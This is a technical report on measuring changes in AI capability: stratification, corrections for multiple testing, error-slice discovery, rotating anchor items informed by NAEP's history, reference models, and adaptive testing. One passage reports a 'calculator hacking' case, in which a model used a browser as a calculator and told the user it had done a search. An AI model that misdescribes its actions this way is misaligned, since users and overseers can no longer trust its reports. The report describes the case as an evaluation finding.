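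*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version developed at the UK's AI Security Institute and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In a Bayesian model, the evaluator states in advance which values of τ are plausible. The paper's first two examples favour values around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. Those examples had hundreds or thousands of items per group, enough to outweigh the assumption. With 20 items and a 50% success rate, a τ of 0.1 would give a stratum's own result only 5% of the weight in its estimate. Evaluators with small strata should therefore try several assumptions and publish the unadjusted results next to the estimates.

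One of the examples also shows why the population needs to be stated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average is about 78%, because most of the items test reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about two-thirds, and describes this as what one would intuitively expect. But the midpoint is right only for someone whose work is half coding and half reasoning, and the relevant figure for a programmer is 47%.

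Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if the narrower of their uncertainty intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is risky in small strata. Suppose an old version solved 150 of 200 items in a stratum, and the new one solved 14 of 20. The intervals are about 69% to 80% for the old version and about 48% to 85% for the new one. The versions count as equivalent under this rule, although the data are consistent with a fall from 75% to 50%. The equivalence tests described in the previous section avoid this problem.

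Another approach pools information across individual items instead of strata. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of distributions to repeated attempts by one system. With 5 attempts per task, its estimates closely matched a reference based on 80 attempts. This method reduces the number of repeated runs needed, but it doesn't add items to a stratum that has too few.

### False alarms

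Testing more strata raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the evaluator tests each of k independent strata at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent change is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 strata and 64% for 20.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of strata. With 20 strata, a change must exceed about 3 standard errors to be significant. The loss on short tasks in the example, at 2.6 standard errors, would be significant with two strata but not with 20. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with q/k, the next with 2q/k and so on. Here k is the number of strata and q is the average share of false findings that the evaluator will accept. With 20 strata and q at 10%, both the gain on long tasks and the loss on short ones would be significant,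 even if nothing else had changed.

Luettgau and colleagues say that a multilevel model needs no such correction, because it estimates all the strata together. Shrinkage reduces false alarms by pulling extreme estimates toward the average, but it gives little protection when τ allows for large differences between strata. For a safety test, an evaluator can choose in advance a few strata that will decide the outcome, test those strictly, and treat a surprising result elsewhere as a reason to collect more items.

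### Groups that nobody listed

A stratified test can't show a change confined to a group of items that nobody thought to make a stratum. In the deduction test from the start of the report, the items clustered by which animal was the right answer, and no designer would have chosen "wolf" as a stratum.

Researchers have developed methods to search for such groups, which they call slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds that of the whole population by a set margin. The items should also be as alike as possible, so that a person can understand what they have in common. Early methods searched through recorded properties of the items, which works only if somebody recorded the right property, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out. Later methods, such as George, Spotlight and Domino, group items by the similarity of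 their numerical representations in a neural network and look for groups with many errors. Most of that work was on image classification.

People still have to judge whether a group makes sense, which takes time. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced this work by choosing which errors to show an annotator. On several slices of a toxicity test, their method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had already defined those slices, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the method would find a group nobody had thought of.

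These methods look for groups where a system does badly, but a masked change may occur where the system still does fairly well. An evaluator can look for changes among the items that the old version solved and the new one fails.

Any search through many groups will turn up large differences by chance. Suppose a system fails 40% of 100 items, and an auditor checks 40 unrelated properties, each of which half the items have. Even if none of the properties matters, the largest difference in error rates will typically be about 23 points. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, therefore split the items in two. Their procedure, JANUS, works as follows:

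1. On the first half, calculate the difference in error rates for each property.
2. Shuffle the labels to make decoy properties, and use the decoys to see how large a difference chance produces.
3. Select the real properties that stand out from the decoys.
4. On the second half, confirm a property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The first test of JANUS used 160 questions, some deliberately made harder, about finding a code in linked tables. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five involved the long chain, so a list of six findings can have far fewer than six causes. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

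To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. Checking on the second half made a large difference:

| Data (number of properties) | JANUS, first half only | JANUS, confirmed | Benjamini–Hochberg, first half only | Benjamini–Hochberg, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables (10) | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue (7) | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
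| LongBench v2 (41) | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The percentages are the chance of at least one false finding. The older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did better in every case and found the same six patterns in the linked tables, so most of the benefit came from the second set of items rather than the decoys.

Because of this caution, JANUS misses most real patterns when samples are small. In simulations with 55 to 80 items in each half, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points or more for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Finding nothing on the two public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model's errors there have no pattern. An evaluator who suspects a pattern but has too few items can write or collect more of that kind to confirm the pattern and measure it.

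If a test has no items of the affected kind, searching its results won't reveal the change. New traffic can supply such items. In a retrospective check, an automated audit of OpenAI's simulated conversations surfaced "calculator hacking", in which a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI identified in the traffic it studied, so the check shows that such an audit can catch an unlisted problem but does not measure how many it would miss.

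## Rotating item sets with anchor items

Even in a well-stratified test, easy items stop providing information as systems improve, and the longer an item stays in use, the more likely it is that a developer or a model has seen it. Replacing the items solves both problems, but if the new items are harder and the new system is better, the score can stay level and a reader can't tell that anything has changed.

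A rotating item set replaces only part of the test at a time. The evaluator divides the items into blocks, each with a similar mix of topics and difficulty. A block enters the test, stays for several editions and then retires, after which the evaluator publishes it. Neighbouring editions share most of their blocks. The items in the shared blocks are the anchors, and the results on them allow the evaluator to put the scores from both editions on one scale. A plan for five editions might look like this:

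| Edition | Blocks in use | New block | Block published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | all | A |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | E | B |
| 3 | C, D, E, F | F | C |
| 4 | D, E, F, G | G | D |
| 5 | E, F, G, H | H | E |

Memorising the answers to a retired block does not help a system on later editions, so outsiders can safely check it for wrong answer keys and other faults. They may find a fault only after someone has relied on the affected scores, but the evaluator can still recalculate them.

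Editions 1 and 4 share block D, but editions 1 and 5 share no items, so the evaluator has to compare them by linking each to an edition in between. A chain of links is less accurate than a single link. If the links have equal and independent random errors, the standard error of a nine-link chain is three times that of one link. Biases in the same direction add up faster. If every link overstates the gain in ability by 0.1 units, nine links overstate the total gain by 0.9.

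### Half the questions kept, half released

The design comes from large school surveys. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. After its first mathematics assessment, in 1972–73, NAEP released about half of the questions and kept the rest for 1977–78, so that it could compare two groups of students on the same questions. It then released about a third of the second set and again carried the others forward (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, also reuses confidential questions from one round to the next.

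At first, NAEP had no overall score and reported the percentage of students who answered each question correctly, so comparing results over time took only subtraction. Linking became important when NAEP introduced reporting scales in its redesign of the early 1980s, because a single score then had to summarize sets of questions that kept changing.

NAEP's early objectives also show why a test can't stay the same forever. In 1970, the mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, and the reading objectives included using a library's card catalogue. A test that kept such items could still measure change precisely, but in skills hardly anyone needed. NAEP eventually split into two surveys. Long-Term Trend continued a smaller version of the original design, while the main survey followed newer ideas of what students should learn. Haertel notes that the two trend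 lines don't quite match in the years both cover.

### Linking two editions

An old system scored 80% on the old edition of a test, and its successor scored 80% on the new edition, with anchor items excluded from both scores. On the anchors, which both systems answered, the old system scored 70% and the successor scored 82%. The equal main scores hide this improvement.

To calculate how much better, the evaluator converts each percentage into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

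logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the Rasch model, the logit equals the system's ability minus the item's difficulty. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains the advantage of this scale. A percentage only counts the items a system solved, while a step of a given size on the logit scale represents the same difference in ability wherever it occurs. The anchors have not changed, so any difference between the two logits must come from ability:

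Change in ability = logit(0.82) − logit(0.70) = 1.52 − 0.85 = 0.67

On the other items, the logit stayed the same although ability rose by 0.67. The new items must therefore be harder by the same amount:

Change in difficulty = 0.67 − [logit(0.80) − logit(0.80)] = 0.67

On this estimate, the successor would have scored about 89% on the old items and the old system about 67% on the new ones, so the unchanged score hid a substantial improvement.

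A small set of anchors makes the estimate very uncertain. With n anchors, the standard error of the change in ability is approximately

SE = √(1 / [n × 0.70 × 0.30] + 1 / [n × 0.82 × 0.18])

The standard error is 0.48 with 50 anchor items, so the gain of 0.67 could easily be chance. With 200 anchor items, the standard error is 0.24, and the gain is almost three times as large.

The calculation also treats all anchors as equally difficult. If half of them are 1.5 units easier than average and half are 1.5 units harder, the same rise from 70% to 82% corresponds to a gain of 0.86 rather than 0.67. Evaluators can avoid this error by estimating each anchor's difficulty from the results of many systems, then finding the ability that best explains each system's pattern of successes and failures.

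### If the anchors have leaked

Linking assumes that a higher score on the anchors means greater ability. Suppose the successor is no better than the old system but has memorised 40% of the anchors. It solves 70% of the remaining anchors, so its anchor score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82%, the same as in the previous example. The evaluator again concludes that ability and difficulty both rose by 0.67, although neither changed.

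| | Real improvement | Leaked anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Old system on old items | 80% | 80% |
| Successor on new items | 80% | 80% |
| Anchors, old system to successor | 70% to 82% | 70% to 82% |
| True change in ability | +0.67 | 0 |
| True change in difficulty | +0.67 | 0 |
| Old system, if rerun on new items | 67% | 80% |

The scores the evaluator normally has are the same in both columns. Without a leak, a level score on the new items would have been correct here, so the anchors made the conclusion worse.

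An evaluator may be able to detect the problem from results on individual anchors. A real gain of 0.67 nearly doubles the odds of success on every anchor, so if the old system solved a hard anchor on 30% of attempts, the successor would solve it on about 46%. If the successor has memorised the answer, it will solve that anchor almost every time. An evaluator who sees some hard anchors jump to 100% while similar ones stay at 30% should drop the suspicious ones and repeat the calculation. Leaked anchors are harder to identify if the leak affected nearly all the anchors, or if exposure helped only a little on each.

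### Rerunning a frozen model

A better check, based on the last row of the table, is to store an older AI model and run it unchanged on both sets of items. A school survey can't do this with its students, because the nine-year-olds who took the old test are eleven two years later. The stored model is called a reference model, and it may be the old system itself or another model of similar age.

If the reference model scores 80% on the old items and 68% on the new ones, the new set is harder by

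logit(0.80) − logit(0.68) = 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.63

This is close to the 0.67 estimated from the anchors, so the successor's improvement looks real. If the reference model had scored 80% on both sets, the evaluator would have had good reason to suspect a leak. METR did this kind of check when it reran GPT-5 and other older models on its enlarged test suite.

A reference model also makes use of every item, not only the anchors. With 500 items in each set, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is about 0.15. But one model may happen to be weak at something that the new items require, so a group of reference models is safer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, link separately fitted sets of items in this way, using models that have answered all of them. They match the average and the spread of those models' abilities on the two scales:

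Ability on old scale = A × ability on new scale + B

A = SD_old / SD_new

B = mean_old − A × mean_new

For example, if the reference models have an average ability of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9 on the old scale, and an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the new one, then A is 1.5 and B is 0.45. A new system with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has an ability of 1.5 × 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.95 on the old one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also uses a panel of models to place newly generated items on an existing scale.

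The method fails if nobody can run the reference model any more. Companies withdraw commercial models and can change what they serve under a model's name. An open model is safer if the evaluator stores its weights and the software that runs it. But after a few years, any frozen model may be too weak for the new items. On a set of 500 items, the logit of a model's score has a standard error of 0.11 when the score is 80%, but 0.32 when it is 2%. The evaluator therefore has to replace reference models gradually, with some overlap, as with blocks of items.

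The reference model may also have seen the old items. Suppose it scores 80% on the old set but would have scored 70% without that exposure. The new set then appears 0.63 units harder than the old one, when the true difference is 0.09. This makes systems tested on the new set look better than they are compared with systems that took the old test without having seen its items. Using a reference model trained before the old items existed avoids the problem.

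Recent topics cause a different error. If the new questions concern events after the reference model's training ended, the model will fail some of them for lack of information. Those questions may be easy for a newer system, so the evaluator will overestimate how much harder the new set is for current systems.

If the old system is still available, the evaluator can run both it and its successor on the new items and compare their scores directly, say 68% against 80%, without using the old items. The old items matter when the evaluator wants to continue a trend that includes systems nobody can run. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for panels of locked model versions that evaluators follow over time. They list this as future research, which suggests that it is not yet common.

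### The NAEP reading anomaly

The main objection to rotating items is that the safest way to measure change is to leave the test alone. NAEP learned this from its 1986 reading assessment. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the results suggested a substantial fall in performance since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Such a large drop in two years was hard to believe, and NAEP delayed its report while researchers looked for the cause.

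Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that a panel of experts blamed declines in NAEP scores on changes in the test's design and administration. Most of the panel thought these changes might have hurt poorer students in particular and so lowered the average. Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, argued that the declines were real.

After NAEP gathered more evidence in its 1988 assessment, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that reading proficiency had fallen slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its earlier level by 1988. Most of the apparent collapse therefore came from changes to the test, though Chall may have been right that there was some decline. The report ended with a rule usually credited to Albert Beaton: "When measuring change,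 do not change the measure." *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the researchers admitted they did not fully understand the results, and that NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its trend.

Anchor items keep part of a test unchanged while the other items are replaced. The 1986 NAEP test repeated questions from 1984, but scores still dropped anomalously. Researchers explained that NAEP had asked the repeated questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) attributes the drop partly to changes in the order of the questions and in the material around them. A student may do worse on the same question if it comes late in a booklet or if there is less time for it. The anomaly therefore supports using anchors, but it is also evidence that they can fail when their context changes.

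The evaluator has to keep an anchor's testing conditions constant, as well as its wording. *Context Effects*, in NAEP's technical documentation, warns that changes in context and time pressure can produce errors too large for measuring small trends. A language model usually receives each test item in a fresh conversation, so item order matters less. Its testing conditions are the harness, meaning the software, tools and settings through which it takes the test. If the new edition allows twice as many steps per task or uses a new version of the judge model, a system may score higher on the anchors without having become more capable.

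When an evaluator has to change the test conditions, running the old and new versions side by side keeps scores comparable over time. When NAEP updated the procedures of its Long-Term Trend survey in 2003–04, it tested some students under the old procedures and others under the new ones, and the results differed by only a few points. AI evaluators can make this comparison more precisely because they can test the same frozen model under both sets of conditions.

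Anchors don't solve the problem of new content. If the old edition consisted of short coding questions and the new one adds week-long projects, the anchors can show whether systems improved on short questions, but not whether an earlier system would have managed the projects. Developers can test a reference model on the new items, but the resulting difference in difficulty has no clear meaning if the projects require other skills. Federiakin argues that developers of psychological tests are better prepared for this because they first define what they want to measure and then write items to fit. Benchmark developers more often collect a large number of items and hope they represent the skill.

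Zwick, Beaton and their co-authors recommended that NAEP use a new item to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Under the same rule, a new block in a rotating AI test would cover new content in the first edition that includes it but contribute to the trend only from the second. A fast-moving capability can change considerably during that one-edition delay.

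### Live benchmarks

Several AI benchmarks replace their items regularly, mainly to limit exposure. *LiveBench* (2025) frequently adds questions based on recent sources and scores the answers automatically, without a judge model. Its questions cover reasoning, coding, mathematics, data analysis, language and instruction following.

Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains that each release fixes a set of tasks and the rules for scoring them, so systems tested on the same release are directly comparable. This doesn't hold across releases, so a system that scores 70% on a 2026 release may be better or worse than one that scored 70% on a 2024 release.

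An evaluator can link the two releases by running the same open model on both. This is fairly easy with Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, because its version of *LiveBench* lets users select a release by date. The maintainers warn, however, that a *LiveBench* update may break their code if it adds a type of task that needs a different scoring method. Such an update would change the measure even if the model stayed the same.

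LiveCodeBench applies the idea to programming by collecting coding contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can test a model on problems published after its training ended. If the model does much worse on these than on earlier problems, it likely saw some of the earlier ones in training, but the contests may also have become harder. An evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by testing an older model that could not have seen either group of problems.

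### Adding new datasets to an old scale

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well anchor items work when a collection of benchmarks keeps growing. Testing every old model on every new dataset would be expensive. Re-estimating all the item difficulties after each addition would also shift the scale, so last year's ability estimates would no longer be comparable with this year's. The paper instead estimates each anchor's properties once and then keeps them fixed, as is standard in educational testing.

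When ability is a single number, the evaluator first estimates the reference models' abilities from their results on the old anchors. Three of these models might have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. If they solve a new item on about 27%, 50% and 73% of attempts, respectively, the item's difficulty is 1. The evaluator repeats this for every item in the new dataset, picks some of the items as further anchors and fixes their values too. A new model then needs to answer only the anchors.

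Habba and colleagues allow for several abilities at once, such as one for mathematics and one for general knowledge. The chance of success on an item becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d))

Here each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a is how much the item depends on that ability, and d is higher for easier items.

They tried this on two collections, one with 395 models and six datasets and the other with 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were within two or three percentage points of the real ones on average. The error didn't grow as the collection grew. In the first collection, each model answered 600 items instead of 28,859.

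Most of that saving doesn't depend on the statistical model. With 100 anchors per dataset, Habba and colleagues' ranking of the models in the first collection had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking on the full datasets, compared with 0.91 for a simple average of 100 random items. With 25 items per dataset, the difference was larger, at 0.88 against 0.82. Re-estimating everything at each step was hardly more accurate than keeping the anchors fixed, which matters more to anyone who wants a stable scale.

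Choosing anchors from across the range of difficulty produced much smaller errors than using only the items that best separated strong models from weak ones. Results on the first collection were unstable with only 25 reference models and became reliable at roughly 100. A laboratory that wants to link two editions of a private test may have far fewer suitable models.

An average error of two or three points is also too large to detect a small decline in one system. Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order. Their experiment is good evidence that the calculation stays accurate over many steps, but it doesn't test whether old anchors keep their difficulty for new generations of models. Permanent anchors become more exposed every year, so a test that uses this method still has to retire them.

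### Whether an item stays equally difficult

Every form of linking assumes that an anchor's difficulty is the same for all the systems being compared. The assumption fails when an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. In AI, the groups may be generations of models, model families from different developers, or models tested in different languages.

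There is little evidence on whether item calibrations hold across model generations. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calibrated items on thousands of models and reports that the calibrated values transferred "reasonably well" to newer models and to model families not used in the calibration. But the churn study of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 found improvements in economics and losses in physics. If all the anchors had been physics questions, linking would have indicated a general decline. Anchors should therefore have the same mix of subjects as the whole test, and the evaluator should check each subject separately.

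Families differ in subtler ways. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five benchmarks. They identified the items on which success depended most on a model's family after allowing for its abilities. They then removed half of the items, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same, and looked at pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other. The table shows how many of these pairs changed order:

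| Benchmark | Most family-dependent half removed | Random half removed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall ranking hardly changed, and no family had a consistent advantage across the benchmarks. Family differences are therefore a minor problem when checking whether a system has improved greatly, but a serious one when measuring small differences between developers. Zheng and Yang caution that a family-dependent item isn't necessarily unfair, because it may measure a real skill that their adjustment for ability missed.

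Anchor items whose difficulty differs between model families can bias a link when the successor comes from a different family than the reference models. If a fifth of the anchors are one unit easier for the successor's family, linking will overstate the successor's ability by about 0.2 units. In the earlier example, that would be almost a third of the apparent gain. Reference models from several families make these items easier to notice.

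Translation changes items' relative difficulty more. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and general knowledge questions in seven. They estimated the items' difficulty separately in each language and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.54 for the mathematics problems and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the knowledge questions, depending on the subject. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

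The average hides large differences between items. Across languages, the rank of the most stable mathematics problem varied by about 3 places out of 250, while the rank of the least stable varied by about 92. If a problem's rank were random in each language, it would vary by about 72 places. The instability came from particular items rather than from a language being harder overall, so Dhar and colleagues recommend screening items individually. A developer who uses translated anchors to link an English test to a Swahili one should keep only those whose relative difficulty stays similar after translation. The models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may have more even skills across languages.

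### The cost of new items

A rotating test never stops costing money. Esposito and Zhang describe the upkeep with a simple equation, where B is the benchmark's validity, δ is the share of it that the benchmark loses in each period, and R is what the evaluator adds by renewing it:

B_next = (1 − δ)B + R

To keep validity constant, R must equal δB. If a test of 500 equally useful items loses 30% of them a year, the evaluator must add 150 good new ones every year. The new items must also be harder than the ones they replace, because the best systems have improved.

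Writing new test items takes scarce experts. In Esposito and Zhang's pay data, professionals earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for AI training and evaluation work than in their main jobs, and 35% to 50% more for the most difficult and specialised quarter of the work. The figures cover more than benchmark writing, so they indicate the price of expert time rather than the cost of an item.

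Esposito and Zhang also argue that private organisations will spend too little on upkeep. A benchmark's owner pays the whole cost, while regulators, customers and other researchers receive much of the benefit. This standard economic argument doesn't depend on the pay data. It applies less to an AI company's internal tests, because the company itself uses the results to decide what to release.

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from November 2025 to January 2026 with five developers of safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Only one updated his benchmark regularly. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he assumed models would soon learn any prompt he had shared. The other four had not changed their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to, although they knew about leaks and saturation.

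Their reasons were mostly practical. Updates took time and money and brought little reward. One developer had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data on mental health conversations, which was hard to get. Those who worked in industry evaluated their own products with internal tests instead of published benchmarks, and kept adapting these tests to user logs, feedback and new attacks.

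The five participants' accounts explain how a safety test can stay in circulation long after its developer has stopped maintaining it. They can't show how common such neglect is, because the researchers recruited this small group mainly through their own contacts. The harms themselves also change. One participant mentioned bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which had recently become common online. A benchmark written before then would have no items on the subject, so its anchors could not reveal that a system had started to give such advice.

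The interviewers suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on who uses which benchmark, and that companies and academics could agree on when to update or retire one. This would give developers a reason to maintain their tests, but someone would still have to pay for the new items.

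## Tests that adapt or add harder items, and what transcripts add

On a rotating test, every system takes the same items in a given edition, and many of those items are too easy or too hard to reveal much about a particular system. An adaptive test instead chooses the items for each system as its results come in. The evaluator needs a bank of items whose difficulty is already known from other systems' results. The test is then a loop:

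1. Start with a guess at the system's ability, usually the middle of the scale, and give an item of about that difficulty.
2. Update the ability estimate from the result.
3. Calculate how much information each remaining item would provide at the new estimate, and give the most informative one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error of the estimate falls below a set value or the test reaches a maximum length.

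Suppose the evaluator starts by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the system solves a first item of difficulty 0, its estimated ability rises to about 0.4, so the next item has about that difficulty. The steps shrink as results accumulate.

A Rasch item provides at most 0.25 units of information, so the test needs at least 45 items for a standard error of 0.3 and 400 for a standard error of 0.1. Items on which the chance of success rises more steeply with ability provide more information, so real adaptive tests can be much shorter.

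### How many items adaptive tests save

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the properties of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. They then tested six other models at many points during training. The table compares their method, Fluid Benchmarking, with random item selection. Rank error is the distance between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much a model's result moves up and down between successive points in training, relative to the overall change.

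| Items and scoring | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, Fluid Benchmarking's adaptive test ranked models barely better than a random selection did, but its results were much steadier. On MMLU, it beat random sampling on both measures while using one-fiftieth as many items. It also selected fewer faulty questions, because these are usually poor at separating strong models from weak ones. Random 100-item tests from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in adaptive tests of the same length.

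In one case, the method showed an apparent improvement that the ordinary score had hidden. During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, the model's accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. Hofmann and colleagues treat a steady rise as a sign of a good measure because more training normally improves a model, but they had no independent proof that this model was still improving.

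ATLAS, which Li and colleagues present in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, stops when its ability estimate reaches a chosen precision, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, with a target standard error of 0.1, it used an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for estimates from 100 random items.

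That error is larger than expected from the target standard error of 0.1, which would mean an average difference of about 0.08 if the whole-bank estimates were exact. Relaxing the target to 0.3 cut the test to 30 items and raised the average difference only to 0.165. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the average difference was 0.064, in line with the target. A small reported standard error doesn't guarantee a small real error, because the calculation depends on the statistical model and the item properties being correct. That assumption is less safe for newer systems. On the science questions in ARC, the average difference was 0.084 for a random group of models but 0.126 for models released after those used to calibrate the items.

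ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative ones, so any two models share only 11% to 23% of their items on average. This limits how often each item is exposed but makes churn harder to measure, because an evaluator can compare two versions item by item only on items both have taken. Giving the new version the old version's items as well solves this problem but makes the test longer.

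### When the bank has no hard items left

An adaptive test can't provide more information than its item bank contains. In the earlier example of 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard items, the estimate for a system at ability 5 had a standard error of 0.88 after all 100 items. An adaptive test would start with roughly the ten hard items, which would give a standard error of 0.98. Stopping there would save 90 items, but no choice of items from this bank could bring the error below 0.88.

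A bank may also contain hard items whose difficulty is unknown. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration model solved all receive practically the same maximum difficulty. A new system that is better than all those models soon reaches these items, and the method can't rank them by difficulty, so solving half of them could reflect a small improvement or a large one. Updating the difficulty estimates with newer models' results helps if those models solve some of the items and fail others. If they solve them all, the evaluator needs harder items.

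### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Harder items can reveal differences between models that an easier test misses. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang give the example of two leading models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on the science test GPQA but were more than 20% apart on the harder SuperGPQA. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, generates harder or easier items only for systems that the existing item bank can't measure well.

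One of its tests covers instruction following. Each item combines a writing task with up to three constraints, such as a required length, and a program checks whether the answer meets them. The researchers had 823 tasks and 83 types of constraint. They built the scale as follows:

1. Generate 500 items by combining tasks and constraints at random.
2. Have nine reference models attempt each item 40 times. These are open models from four families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters.
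3. Keep the items that at least one reference model solved on 20% to 80% of its attempts. This left 183 anchor items.
4. Fit the Rasch model to estimate the items' difficulties and the reference models' abilities, and fix the difficulties.

On this scale the reference models' abilities run from −1.25 to 0.96. A new system first takes an adaptive test made of anchor items. If its ability falls within the range, the test ends there. Otherwise, a search program tries out new combinations of tasks and constraints on the system. It gives each item a reward based on the observed success rate p:

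Reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. The program favours tasks and constraints that have earned high rewards. It adds constraints when items are too easy and removes them when items are too hard. The nine reference models then attempt the new items, and their results place those items on the existing scale.

The 183 anchors are therefore enough only if the abilities of the systems under test lie within the reference models' range. Wang, Yu and Zhang acknowledge that future models may fall outside that range, so the method includes a search.

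They checked the scale by leaving out one reference model at a time. The order of the items hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.988, and the omitted model's ability moved by at most 0.045. Individual items were less stable, with about one shift in twenty exceeding 0.5. In all four subjects they tested, the typical shift was at least 2.5 times what chance variation in the answers would produce, so the choice of reference models affects the scale.

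They also ran the search on each reference model. The Rasch model predicted average success rates of 35% to 56% on the items generated for each one, reasonably close to the intended 50%. Stronger models received harder items.

The most relevant check used five models from other families. Four fell within the reference models' ability range, and their adaptive estimates differed from estimates based on all 183 anchors by an average of 0.24. The fifth, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of 1.38, above the strongest reference model. Its estimate rose to 1.76 when 49 new items were added to all the anchors, and to 1.99 when they were added only to the anchors from its adaptive test. The reported standard errors, 0.03 and 0.04, were far smaller than the gap between these two estimates because they leave out uncertainty about the items' difficulties. The experiment shows that the scale can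 be extended, but not how accurately, because only one model was above the range and its true ability is unknown.

The scale can't extend indefinitely either, because the reference models have to solve the new items some of the time. The strongest reference model, with an ability of 0.96, would solve an item at difficulty 1.76 on about 31% of attempts, and an item at difficulty 5 on less than 2%. Measuring a far more capable system would require stronger reference models. It might also require new kinds of task, because the search can only combine the tasks and constraints it already has.

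### Regressions on easy cases

An adaptive test selects items that the system has about a 50% chance of getting right. This gives a precise estimate of ability but leaves out most of the cases the system normally handles well. Suppose a new version improves from 50% to 65% on hard requests but falls from 99% to 90% on easy ones. If 80% of real requests are easy, overall success falls from 89.2% to 85.0%. The adaptive test would include hardly any easy items, so it would show a gain in ability of about 0.6 logits, with a small standard error.

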